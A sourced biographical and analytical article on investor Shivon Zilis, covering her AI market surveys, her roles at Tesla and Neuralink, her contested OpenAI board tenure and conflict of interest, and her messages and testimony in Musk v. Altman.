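# Shivon Zilis: investor, OpenAI director, Neuralink executive and witness in Musk v. Altman

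## Published work and career: Bloomberg Beta, Tesla and Neuralink

Shivon Zilis (born 1986) is a Canadian investor and technology executive. She became known at Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund, for her annual charts of artificial intelligence start-ups. She began advising OpenAI in 2016, sat on its nonprofit board from 2020 to March 2023, and has held senior posts at Elon Musk's companies, chiefly Neuralink, which makes brain implants. She and Musk have four children. Her record matters to AI governance because OpenAI's board was responsible for holding a leading AI developer to a charitable purpose, and for about three years she served on it while working for Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI and went on to start a competitor. When Musk sued OpenAI, Zilis at first joined him as a co-plaintiff and later gave evidence that both sides used.

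### OpenAI and Musk v. Altman

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its founders included Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and supplied most of the early money; Sam Altman, now its chief executive; Greg Brockman, now its president; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher in neural networks. In August and September 2017 these four argued over how to pay for far more computing power, while Zilis acted as a go-between. They never agreed, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site that covered the trial, and Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Its investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, so its few directors had the final say over the whole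 organisation.

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. That November he added Microsoft as a defendant and Zilis as a co-plaintiff. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk relied on the idea of a charitable trust, in which the law requires the recipient of donated assets to use them for the donors' stated charitable purpose. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had broken that duty, above all in a 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained wider rights to OpenAI's technology. He also accused the two of trying to enrich themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he sought up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of both men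 and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### The machine intelligence surveys

Zilis's reputation in AI predates these events and comes from three market surveys. She published the first in December 2014, after spending three months of evenings and weekends looking up every artificial intelligence, machine learning or data start-up she could find, 2,529 in all. She later put the text of the surveys on a web page that she describes as a museum of the years 2014 to 2016. The page opens with the last survey, O'Reilly's *The Current State of Machine Intelligence 3.0*.

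The chart shows only a small part of that list. A company qualified if learning methods were a defining part of its technology. Zilis then sorted the companies by how they described themselves and put each in one category, even if it fitted several. She compared the admission rate to that of Yale or Harvard and called it "perhaps equally arbitrary". In *DiligenceEngine Included in "The Current State of Machine Intelligence"*, Waisberg (2015) was pleased to find his company under the legal heading and noted that the chart held far fewer than 2,529 names. That number therefore describes how widely Zilis searched, and readers cannot reconstruct her selection from the chart.

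She chose the label "machine intelligence" to cover both artificial intelligence and machine learning, because each of those terms drew objections. When she wrote "artificial intelligence", people argued over which companies qualified, and when she wrote "machine learning", they thought she was slighting deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. In a 2016 interview, Fast Forward Labs' *Shivon Zilis on the Machine Intelligence Landscape*, she narrowed the definition to learning algorithms, which make a system more intelligent as it takes in more data. The 2014 chart had layers for core and supporting technologies and a large area for applications, which she divided into those that reinvent the enterprise, whole industries and "ourselves". She left out firms that only stored or processed data.

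Zilis said she had made the chart as an investor, and the taxonomy helped her spot crowded and empty markets. Bloomberg's *The Current State of Machine Intelligence*, a company notice about the chart, mentions input from the fund's portfolio companies and from colleagues. At the end of the survey, Zilis listed the fund's investments in companies on the chart, except for two whose names were still secret.

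A year later, in *The current state of machine intelligence 2.0*, Zilis (2015) identified two changes. Autonomous systems had arrived, both physical (such as self-driving cars and drones) and virtual (such as conversational software agents), and start-ups had begun to move from general platforms to particular business problems. Corporate buyers had told her the earlier pitches sounded like snake oil. They wanted to know which of their problems a product would solve, but the sellers wanted to talk about algorithms. By her account, agents were the bigger novelty. She told Fast Forward Labs that the category had not existed two years before, when companies mostly sold their core technology as an API, an interface through which other programs call on a service.

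Zilis wrote the third survey, *The current state of machine intelligence 3.0* (Zilis and Cham, 2016), with James Cham, her partner at Bloomberg Beta. It appeared in November 2016 and covered a third more companies than the first. It gives the clearest account of what the fund meant by "problem first" investing. The fund looked for founders who began with a problem and then picked whatever method suited it, whether or not it was fashionable. By then it had backed 35 companies working on 35 problems, from security to recruiting. The reasoning was commercial. A product for one industry's problem had a better chance of lasting, because few buyers could use a general tool without help, and those who understood one often bought its supplier to keep it from rivals. Zilis and Cham called the start-ups that sold out early "Peter Pans" because they never got to grow up.

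The chart had also gained a "stack", a set of ready-made building blocks, such as Google's TensorFlow library, that an ordinary company could use to make its own system. In a companion article in Harvard Business Review's *The Next Analytics Age* (2016), Zilis and Cham used the new layout to advise executives to first give staff productivity tools, then use data the company had never been able to analyse, and then rebuild the software itself.

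### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Some of the predictions are too vague to score. She also predicted that almost another tenth of the private companies on her first chart would be sold by the end of 2015, but did not follow up with a count. Three of the predictions are worth comparing with the present.

In 2014 Zilis expected big companies, especially those with consumer products, to have a disproportionate advantage because huge datasets and constant use let them keep tuning their algorithms. She also expected corporations to draw researchers out of universities and produce many of the main advances. She was right about the move out of universities and about half right about which companies would gain. The strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google existed when she wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI had no search engine or social network to supply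 data, but they needed so much money and computing power that they became tied to big companies anyway. Her broader point about size was therefore more accurate than her explanation of it. She also predicted a "peace dividend", as departing staff and published research spread the technology. Former OpenAI staff did found Anthropic, and the best freely downloadable models are only some months behind the leaders, but the leading laboratories now keep their strongest models to themselves.

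The forecast about agents was less accurate. Zilis and Cham compared future software assistants to a chief executive's staff, in which different people run the diary, write speeches and do research, each with separate data. They thought there might be one interface "to rule them all", but not one agent. Ten years on, a single general-purpose model can draft the speech, do the research, write code and split a large job among copies of itself. Companies still sell specialised products, but often with the same few models underneath. Zilis and Cham were describing the technology they could see at the time, and the single interface they allowed for is roughly how most people now use AI. Zilis had made a more accurate forecast in 2015, in a post for the news site TechCrunch, when she predicted that within five years everyone would be using tools that build machine intelligence into daily work.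 That happened later than she thought, and mostly through general models rather than the tools she had expected, which would be trained on data from a single field.

The last of the three is about risk. Zilis and Cham wrote in 2016 that the danger for "the next few years" was that executives would make bad decisions about which capabilities to build, not the one in dystopian films. This holds up well enough as a short-range forecast, but it is a poor guide to the problems of 2026, when developers themselves concede that their methods for keeping models to human intentions are imperfect. Helen Toner, who joined OpenAI's board while Zilis was on it, testified that she spends the largest share of her working time on catastrophic risks from AI.

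### Her public views on AI

The surveys and interviews from 2014 to 2016 take an optimistic view of the technology and mostly cover whether anyone would buy it. They also include views on trust, work and regulation.

The Harvard Business Review article explains the difficulty of trusting learning systems better than the surveys do. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as those for approving a loan, and they stay the same until someone rewrites them. A learning system derives its rules from data. These rules can be too complex for any person to write, they give probable answers instead of certain ones, and they can get worse without anyone noticing as the business changes. A company therefore has to decide how much power to give the model and how often to check it. On a podcast, Zilis defined agents as "things we can trust that act as an extension of ourselves" and complained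 of "a tendency to throw AI at every problem", according to O'Reilly's summary, *Shivon Zilis on the machine intelligence landscape, and Bot Day wrap-up* (2016).

She was optimistic about the technology's effect on work. She told Fast Forward Labs that start-ups in the field tended to promise knowledge workers help with their jobs, and that she had not seen them market products as replacements for workers, though marketing is weak evidence of how a product will affect employment. But she took the loss of skill seriously, and in the TechCrunch post compared it to the effect of autopilots on pilots. She proposed designing tools that teach users while helping them.

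The 2015 survey has a passage on regulation that reads oddly given her later role as a guardian of OpenAI's mission. She wrote that many products, such as automated diagnosis, drones, self-driving cars and credit decisions, would start in legal grey areas. According to her, some companies coped by going to the least regulated countries, some kept a low profile and put off the regulatory discussion for as long as they could, and the largest used their power to change the rules. She neither endorsed nor criticised these approaches, which was normal for an investor's briefing.

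None of these texts dwells on machines that surpass human intelligence, the subject she put first in court. She testified in May 2026 that at 13 she had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book about such machines, and had gone back to it 10 to 15 times. Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* that, when asked about divided loyalties, she answered that she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity". Her published work and her testimony do not contradict each other, since a venture fund's market survey is an unlikely place to state such beliefs. The surveys have the advantage that she wrote them before there was any lawsuit. Her testimony is sworn, but she gave it as an executive of the plaintiff's company, about conduct that OpenAI's lawyers were attacking.

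### From IBM to Tesla

Zilis studied economics and philosophy at Yale, graduated in 2008 and went to work at IBM. She told Fast Forward Labs that she helped with a study there of how the work of chief financial officers was changing, then joined a team looking for a role for IBM in microfinance, or very small loans. She moved on to Bloomberg, where she and a colleague, Matt Turck, developed a system for classifying data companies, which grew into the surveys. She was a founding member and partner at Bloomberg Beta, a fund whose only investor was Bloomberg. According to her usual biography, she worked there from 2012 to 2018.

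Zilis's connection with OpenAI began in 2016. She testified that Brockman offered her the post of chief operating officer and that she turned it down because OpenAI had no products yet and so, in her view, no operations to run. She offered to be an unpaid adviser for 10 hours a week instead. The November 2016 survey praises OpenAI for opening world-class research to everybody, and its disclosure lists the fund's investments but not her advisory work. She may have started that work only after the survey went to press, and an unpaid role was not an investment. Still, the survey is the earliest overlap between her published opinions and her private ties to an organisation.

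She met Musk through OpenAI and by 2017 was working for him. Accounts of her testimony differ on what she did and for which companies. Local News Matters reports that she worked at SpaceX, Neuralink and Tesla. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, lists senior roles at Tesla, xAI and Neuralink. The account closest to her own words is a courtroom report by Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge, carried on the site techyes, in which Zilis described her job as Musk's "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI", starting in 2017.

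All three accounts agree on Tesla and Neuralink, so those posts are well established. The SpaceX and xAI claims each rest on one reporter's paraphrase. The xAI claim is weaker, because the best-documented link between Zilis and that company is a 2023 text message, quoted by Hinchliffe, in which a friend only suggested that Musk put her on its board. Zilis also counted OpenAI as part of Musk's portfolio for a period when she was advising OpenAI in her own right.

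From 2017 to 2019, according to her biographies, Zilis was a project director at Tesla in the group responsible for chip design and Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The start overlaps with her last year or so at Bloomberg Beta, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 to 100 hours a week she said she worked for Musk, unless she was doing little at the fund before she formally left. Musk told the court she had been a senior adviser and "chief of staff", according to KRDO, but she denied the second title, according to the report on techyes. She said that she looked for bottlenecks and fixed them, and that "it was just bananas". That suggests she was a troubleshooter with access to Musk and no fixed department, which would explain why the accounts vary so much.

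### Neuralink

Neuralink, founded in 2016, develops brain–computer interfaces, devices that read electrical activity in the brain and use software to turn it into computer commands. A surgeon places its N1 implant in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. For now, the company aims to let people with paralysis operate a computer by thought. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had the operation in January 2024, and Vance's *The Merge* describes how he learned to move a cursor with his mind. Most of the threads later came loose, and the company changed the procedure for the next patient.

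By November 2026 more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind a maker uses to seek permission to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant is still investigational and has not been approved, and that the company did not announce how many people would take part or for how long. Neuralink invites recruits through a notice on its *Apply* page.

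Much less is on record about what Zilis does at Neuralink. Her title has been given as director or senior director of operations and special projects. The fullest description of her duties, that she oversees key projects between neuroscience and the computer interface, comes from 商傳媒's *Neuralink高管希馮·澤利斯證實情斷馬斯克 將續共親職並聚焦技術創新* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an Indian newspaper's story. That description is third-hand and vague enough to fit many jobs at the company. In her testimony about hours and bottlenecks, Zilis described her work for Musk generally and named no Neuralink project. This is too little evidence to credit her with the trials or to blame her for the company's troubles in the same years, which included the FDA's rejection of its first application for human tests in 2022 and complaints over the deaths of test animals. An operations executive may have had a hand in any of these,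 but her title alone doesn't show that she did.

She still appears to hold a post at Neuralink. Hinchliffe called her a Neuralink executive in May 2026, and so did Libertad Digital's *Elon Musk y Shivon Zilis rompen "sin previo aviso" su peculiar relación* (2026) on 2 October. The October coverage followed her announcement that her relationship with Musk had ended, and 商傳媒 wrote that the two would keep working together at Neuralink. These are journalists' descriptions, and a company statement would be better evidence. Tesla's October 2026 proxy statement to shareholders lists Musk as Neuralink's chief executive, so if she is still there, she works at a company he owns and runs.

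### Shield AI

Her one prominent post outside Musk's companies is on the board of Shield AI, a defence company that makes autonomous drones. She joined it in September 2023, six months after leaving OpenAI's board. As an investor in 2016, she had written the term sheet, a short document setting out the terms of an investment, for Shield AI's first funding round. The disclosure in that year's survey lists the company among Bloomberg Beta's holdings.

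## The OpenAI board seat in official records and sworn accounts

Accounts differ on when Zilis became a director. When OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit subsidiary on 11 March 2019, it listed her as one of five non-employees on the nonprofit's eight-member board. *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024), the filing that made her a co-plaintiff in Musk v. Altman, reportedly gives the same date. But according to Local News Matters' account of her testimony, she joined in 2020, and most press coverage uses that year.

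The tax returns suggest that Zilis joined OpenAI's board in 2020. US charities must list every director, paid or unpaid, in a public annual return called Form 990. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database page that collects the names and pay from all of the nonprofit's returns, lists Sue Yoon as a director for 2018 and 2019 but does not list Zilis. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists Zilis and no longer includes Yoon. The other seven directors are the same as in 2019, so Zilis seems to have taken Yoon's seat.

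OpenAI's returns also list people who served for only part of a year. The 2021 return lists both Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who left the board that autumn, and Helen Toner, who joined in September. If Zilis had been a director in March 2019, the 2019 return should list her. By the same reasoning, Yoon had probably left by the end of 2019.

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber searched archived copies of OpenAI's website the day after the board fired Altman in November 2023. The home page that OpenAI published on the day of the 2019 post listed Yoon and not Zilis. The website still did so in November 2019, the month Yoon left, according to her LinkedIn profile. Loeber wondered whether someone in marketing had made a mistake, but it would be strange for Brockman and Sutskever to miss it, since they signed the post and both sat on the board. OpenAI may instead have changed the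 names later. According to a footnote in the post, the list is correct as of 11 March 2019 and leaves out later updates. The footnote reads as if it was added afterwards. A copy of the post archived that week would show whether the names were changed.

| Record | Date of record | Evidence on the start date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post on OpenAI LP | March 2019 | Zilis a director on 11 March 2019 |
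| OpenAI's website, as found by Loeber | March and November 2019 | Yoon listed, Zilis not |
| Return for 2019, in ProPublica's database | Covers 2019 | Yoon listed, Zilis not |
| Return for 2020, filed by OpenAI | Signed November 2021 | Zilis listed, Yoon not |
| Amended complaint | November 2024 | Reportedly 11 March 2019 |
| Zilis's testimony, in Local News Matters | May 2026 | 2020 |

The later date, 2020, is much better supported. Chris Clark, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, signed the 2020 return under penalty of perjury, and OpenAI stated in the return that every director had received a copy before filing. The complaint adds little if its lawyers took the date from the post. None of these records gives a day in 2020. If that year is right, Zilis served for about three years and had no vote when OpenAI announced its new structure. Toberoff and Parkkinen date the partnership's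 legal formation to September 2018, under the name SummerSafe.

### What the board controlled

The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the complaint quotes, dedicated its property to AI research for the public benefit and ruled out private gain. From 2019 the nonprofit's directors were also in charge of a business, OpenAI LP, whose first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment.

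Two rules were meant to stop directors from profiting from their own decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in OpenAI LP at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any payout to investors or staff. Neither rule covered directors' jobs outside OpenAI, so unless Zilis held a stake of her own, she could vote on these decisions while working for Musk.

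In practice, OpenAI's directors answered mainly to one another, because no outside body elected them. OpenAI reported in its 2020 return that it had no members and that nobody else could appoint the board. By the 2023 return, it described the directors as its members, who elected the directors and approved certain major transactions. That wording is relevant to Zilis's later claim that she had been a member of the nonprofit.

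OpenAI counted four of its eight directors in 2020 as independent. That part of the form doesn't name them, but Zilis was probably not among them, because she was the only outside director OpenAI paid. She received $200,000 that year for an average of 10 hours a week. This was more than the nonprofit itself paid anyone else on the return, though several employees earned more in total because the subsidiary also paid them. The other outside directors, Reid Hoffman, Karnofsky, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, averaged three hours a week and received nothing. Zilis had also offered OpenAI 10 hours a week as an unpaid adviser in 2016, so the money may have covered advice as well as board meetings. Her pay fell to $100,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022, both from related companies, and to nothing in 2023, according to ProPublica. Will Hurd, a former congressman who joined the board in 2021, also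 received $75,000 in 2022, which suggests that her pay was by then an ordinary director's fee.

OpenAI answered "no" to the form's question about whether any director had a family or business relationship with another director, officer or key employee. The question did not cover Zilis's other tie, to Musk, because he had left the board two years earlier.

### Microsoft, Helion and ChatGPT

Zilis's most consequential known act on the board was voting in 2023 for the $10 billion agreement that extended OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, brought out the vote in cross-examination. Musk told the court that the other founders "stole the charity" in this deal, but Zilis, who was close to him, had approved it. By November 2024 she was suing over the partnership.

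The vote hurts Musk's case, but how much depends on what the directors knew when they cast it. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being informed about things". Zilis also doubted Altman's candour and gave examples in court, but Local News Matters does not report her saying that he misled her about Microsoft. Without that, the simplest reading is that she thought the agreement was acceptable at the time.

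One of her examples was a proposal for OpenAI to buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company that had not yet shown it could generate power at scale. Altman and Brockman, who both had money in Helion, told the board about their interests and did not vote. Zilis still found the proposal unlike any other deal the board had considered. Field and Lopatto, who covered the trial live for The Verge, quote her asking why OpenAI would want to place a "major bet on a speculative technology".

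Zilis's evidence on Helion fits Musk's accusation that Altman and Brockman were trying to enrich themselves, and a director is right to be suspicious when a strange deal would benefit the chief executive. But by her own account, both men disclosed their interests and left the vote to others, as a conflict policy normally requires. She objected to the deal on its merits. They had also disclosed more to the board about Helion than she had about Musk for much of her term.

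Her other complaint was about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" over a release "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Field and Lopatto, reporting from the courtroom, write that she attributed the concern to the "entire board". She presumably meant the six outsiders, since the other three directors that year, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, ran the company that released it.

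Toner's testimony supports Zilis's general point, since she also said the board learned of product releases after the fact. Musk's lawyers offered both women's evidence, but Toner had no tie to Musk comparable to Zilis's, and she had voted to remove Altman in 2023 partly because of his "resistance to board oversight". Two directors with different reasons to criticise Altman gave similar accounts, so the complaint that management kept the outside directors poorly informed is fairly strong. The accounts are weaker evidence that Altman broke a rule, because neither identifies a requirement that he notify the board before releasing a product.

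### Her ties to Musk

Zilis had worked for Musk since 2017, and Altman knew this when he invited her to join the board. She told the court that her role as go-between had included letting Altman know when Musk was "in a good headspace" for a conversation. Her appointment was still odd, given how Musk's own departure from the board had been explained. When he left in February 2018, OpenAI said publicly that he wanted to avoid potential conflicts, as Loeber notes, although journalists reported a struggle over leadership. Two years later the board appointed someone who worked for his companies. Zilis had also asked Musk in 2018 whether she should stay close to the other founders to keep information flowing, and he had told her to.

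OpenAI appears to have had a written conflict-of-interest policy throughout her service, since it reported having one in its returns for 2020 and 2023. Directors had to disclose once a year any interests that could give rise to a conflict. Enforcement was light. OpenAI explained in its return for 2021 that the Secretary reminded directors of the policy each year and answered their questions. This approach relied on directors to volunteer the facts and did little to uncover anything a director chose to conceal.

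Zilis gave birth to twins in 2021, while she was a director. Musk was the father, and the two had agreed to keep that confidential. Even her family did not know. She testified that she and Musk had a romantic encounter years earlier and then became friends, and that the children were conceived by IVF after he offered to be the donor. Without the policy's text, it is unclear whether its annual disclosure covered family ties of this kind. But such policies are meant to reveal interests like this one, in which a director's co-parent also employs her and once tried to take control of the organisation.

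The board learned in July 2022, because of press inquiries and reports, that Musk was the father of Zilis's children. According to Local News Matters, she told Altman and Brockman after a media outlet told her that it was about to publish the news. Lopatto's *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* differs slightly in saying that Zilis called her father first and then Altman, and that Brockman testified he had found out from news reports. When Brockman, a friend since 2013, asked her about it, she told him that her relationship with Musk was "platonic" and that she had used IVF, which satisfied him. The board then considered whether she should stay and decided that she could.

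By then at least six months had passed since the birth, and perhaps a year or more. "Platonic" may have been accurate for that period, but it left out the earlier romance. Whether they were romantically involved was also the less important part of the problem, because two people raising children together have a lasting reason to protect each other's interests even if they are not a couple.

Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was on the board. Lopatto does not believe her, and argues that someone who had held things back from OpenAI for Musk in 2017 would have told him about the Microsoft deals too. Gold's CNN report, *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, describes her as effectively a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until he started his own AI company in 2023. But a go-between can carry messages that both sides want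 delivered without leaking the board's confidential business. Neither reporter cites a message in which she passed Musk board information while she was a director. Her denial is the only direct evidence, and it comes from an interested witness.

### Her resignation

Zilis is usually said to have resigned on 23 March 2023, the date Loeber gives, but OpenAI's return for that year lists her as a director only through 25 February. The return also gives an earlier date than Loeber for the end of Hurd's service, 31 May rather than 13 July. Loeber may have been using the dates on which departures became public. The return misdates Altman's departure from the board as 19 November 2023, two days after the directors removed him. But a two-day error is easier to make than a four-week one, so Zilis's service probably ended formally in February and outsiders learned of it in March.

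Her reason for leaving the board did not become clear until the lawsuit. In November 2023, Loeber wrote "reasons unknown." In her sworn pretrial deposition, Zilis said that Altman had called to say he had heard Musk was starting a competitor, and that she replied, "Well if that's true, this is the time to resign." According to Lopatto, she no longer remembered the call by the time of the trial.

In texts to a friend from that time, Zilis wrote that she had to resign because "E's effort has become well-known", and that when the father of her children was going to recruit from OpenAI "there is nothing to be done". Hinchliffe reports that she was "bummed" because the seat had been a good way to keep contributing while raising children. Lopatto takes the messages as a sign that she already knew about xAI, Musk's new company, and had stayed until other people found out. The wording supports that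 reading, because "has become well-known" is an odd way to describe something she had only just learned, and she also knew of the plan to recruit. But the texts do not show how long she had known. A few days would be unremarkable, but several months would mean that she had sat on OpenAI's board while knowing that her employer was building another AI company.

Zilis's departure was one of three that shrank the board from nine members to six. Hoffman left shortly before her and Hurd a few months after, and nobody replaced them. Four of the remaining six removed Altman that November. Loeber thinks the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. The numbers make this plausible, but it depends on how Zilis would have voted.

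### Was disclosure enough?

There is a fair case for the board's handling of the conflict. It knew from the start that Zilis worked for Musk, and it learned of the children about eight months before she left. The directors could then weigh her usefulness against the risk, and a conflict of interest does not always require a resignation. Musk had no rival AI company of his own in 2022, and she left when he started one. Her vote for Microsoft is also hard to explain if she was on the board to serve him. OpenAI tolerated other awkward ties too. D'Angelo kept his seat while building Poe, a chatbot platform that, as Loeber points out, partly competed with OpenAI's products.

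The first objection is that the board couldn't review Zilis's conflict while it was hidden, and it stayed hidden until a news outlet was about to publish it. Karnofsky, by comparison, left in 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. His conflict was more urgent because it involved a direct competitor, but he did not wait for a reporter to raise it. Lopatto calls Brockman and the board "incredibly naive" for keeping Zilis after they knew.

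The criticism of Zilis is strongest for the period before July 2022, when she withheld a fact that her fellow directors needed. After that, the responsibility was largely theirs, because they had the main facts, knew about her job, and could have asked her to stay out of any decision involving Musk or his companies. Neither Local News Matters nor Lopatto mentions such a condition. The minutes of that discussion would show whether the board set one and how closely it questioned her before letting her stay.

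## Private messages between Zilis, Musk and OpenAI's founders

Zilis's published messages come mostly from three periods: the 2017 talks about OpenAI's future, the months around Musk's exit in February 2018, and her time as a director from 2020 to early 2023. Very few date from after she resigned. In 2017 and 2018 she advised OpenAI and worked for Musk, and the founders used her to reach him. As a director she owed the nonprofit a duty of loyalty, so passing its confidential plans to Musk could have been a breach. The messages that damaged her most at the trial were written before she had that duty.

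### The 2017 talks

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. Sutskever also thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Donations were unlikely to cover that, so the founders discussed a for-profit company, then argued over who would control it.

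OpenAI (2024) published some of Zilis's texts from those weeks. On 13 July she asked Brockman how a meeting with Musk had gone. Brockman replied that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. Musk also planned to ask someone for a donation, and Zilis apparently replied that she would "try to work it for ya". At this stage she was helping both sides, and Brockman confided in her freely.

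On 20 August Zilis wrote that OpenAI was "likely to realize this week" that Musk had put his $5 million donation for the quarter on hold, and warned of the psychological effect "if they find out". Musk told Brockman and Sutskever on 1 September, according to Lopatto. So for at least 12 days Zilis knew that the main donor had stopped paying an organisation she advised, while it was negotiating with him. An adviser with only OpenAI's interests in mind would have wanted the founders to know, although it was Musk's money and arguably his news to give.

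Her longest known report to Musk is an email from the same month. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises it as a recap of a meeting with Brockman and Sutskever that left seven questions open. The two men would accept Musk giving the company more time and having more control, or less of both, but not more control with less time. They wanted to raise far more than $100 million at the start, because the data centre alone might cost that much. Brockman was fairly set on equal shares. The two also asked whether the others could overrule Musk if they all disagreed with him about the company's direction.

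According to Zilis, "*The* non-negotiable" for the founders was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk could control the company for the first two or three years, but would then have to give up majority control, whatever had happened to the other three. Musk replied, "This is very annoying." He told her to encourage them to start a company, and added, "I've had enough."

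Zilis seems to have reported the founders' position accurately, even though she had little sympathy for it. On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", the same objection she had passed on weeks earlier. In an email to Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, she wrote that the two of them could "argue that's stupid all we want" but the founders were "holding firm".

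Zilis also relayed Musk's terms to the founders, telling Brockman on 4 September that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent of the new company. Brockman was trying to work out what the shares would be worth in practice, since the board would hold all the power and Musk would always have at least three seats or a quarter of the total, whichever was greater. That month Birchall sent Musk an ownership table that listed Musk at 51.2 per cent and the other three founders at about 11 per cent each. The talks collapsed on 20 September, when Musk answered Brockman and Sutskever's email with "Discussions are over" and copied Zilis. She then emailed Musk an account of how Altman felt about Brockman and Sutskever.

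Zilis continued to relay Musk's conditions after the collapse. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), in early October she told Brockman and Sutskever that he wanted them to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for a time and agree not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They never accepted. They asked her whether a for-profit company with Musk was still possible, and she said he had told her it might be, but not for another six to nine months. This is OpenAI's account, written during the lawsuit, and it does not reproduce a message from her.

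Musk seems at one point to have suggested that Zilis, Birchall and his chief of staff, Sam Teller, join OpenAI's board, which would have given him control of the nonprofit. Zilis wrote to Teller that she had not shared the suggestion with the OpenAI team, according to Lopatto.

By the end of 2017 Musk was thinking about an AI laboratory inside Tesla. Zilis testified that a seat for Altman on Tesla's board was "on the table" around then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). Lopatto writes that Musk offered Altman the seat. Zilis also sent Musk a list of ideas she had come up with to save him time. Three of them involved developing AGI at Tesla, and one would have made OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary. Another was to hire Demis Hassabis, who headed Google DeepMind, the laboratory Musk feared most.

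In court, Zilis explained her role by saying of Musk and the other founders, "Candidly they were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes," Hinchliffe reports. That explains the recaps and the relayed terms, but not the list of ideas or her silence about the donations and the board seats. She was a go-between who worked for one side, and the founders knew who employed her, though they may not have realised how much she was holding back.

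### Musk's exit in 2018

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the founders, copying Zilis, that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". In February he told them on a video call that he was leaving the board. OpenAI's (2025) motion for summary judgment dates his resignation to 21 February. The best-known exchange between Zilis and Musk is from that month, and Field thinks it may have come just after the call.

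Zilis asked Musk whether he would prefer her to stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or to start distancing herself. She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and that she wanted guidance on "how to do right by you". Musk preferred that she stay close and friendly. He added that Tesla would actively try to hire three or four people from OpenAI and he expected more to follow without active recruiting.

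Zilis and Musk went on to discuss whom to approach. She told him that Sutskever had been "visibly devastated" after the call and that there was "some probability you could get Ilya if you wanted him". This is worse for her than the question about information, because she was still involved with OpenAI and was using what she had seen of its leading researcher's distress to help Musk judge whether he could hire him away.

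In the same conversation, Zilis urged Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down, because she saw a "very low probability of a good future" otherwise, though Musk doubted he could. Her message counts in her favour because she wrote it privately, eight years before she told a jury that her allegiance was to the best outcome for AI. Her fear about who would control the technology was evidently real. But in 2018 she looked to Musk to act on it, and she may have seen no conflict between serving him and serving the mission.

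At the trial Zilis explained the texts by saying that the founders were going through a "weird half-breakup". Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, showed that she had not remembered this at her deposition and remarked, "Your long-lost memories have been recovered." The judge sustained an objection to the remark. The late recollection weakens her explanation, but other messages support it. Musk told a friend in November 2018 that he still gave OpenAI some money and heard from Altman every few weeks. The two sides were still in contact, so Zilis could have been a friendly intermediary rather than a spy.

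Zilis kept giving Musk information. In April she told him who was likely to invest in OpenAI's first funding round and that Adam D'Angelo was in line to take his board seat. In July she updated him on the round and passed on gossip about DeepMind, some of which she had heard from Altman. None of this was necessarily secret from Musk, because Altman himself sent him the terms of the planned investment in August.

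### Her years as a director

Field's list of exhibits, which runs to 30 April 2026, includes no messages between Zilis and Musk from her time on the board. Lawyers introduced more exhibits when she testified on 6 May, but the board-era messages that reporters quote are her texts to a friend about resigning. The other messages from that period that OpenAI and Musk have released are her exchanges with Altman, in which he asks her for help with Musk.

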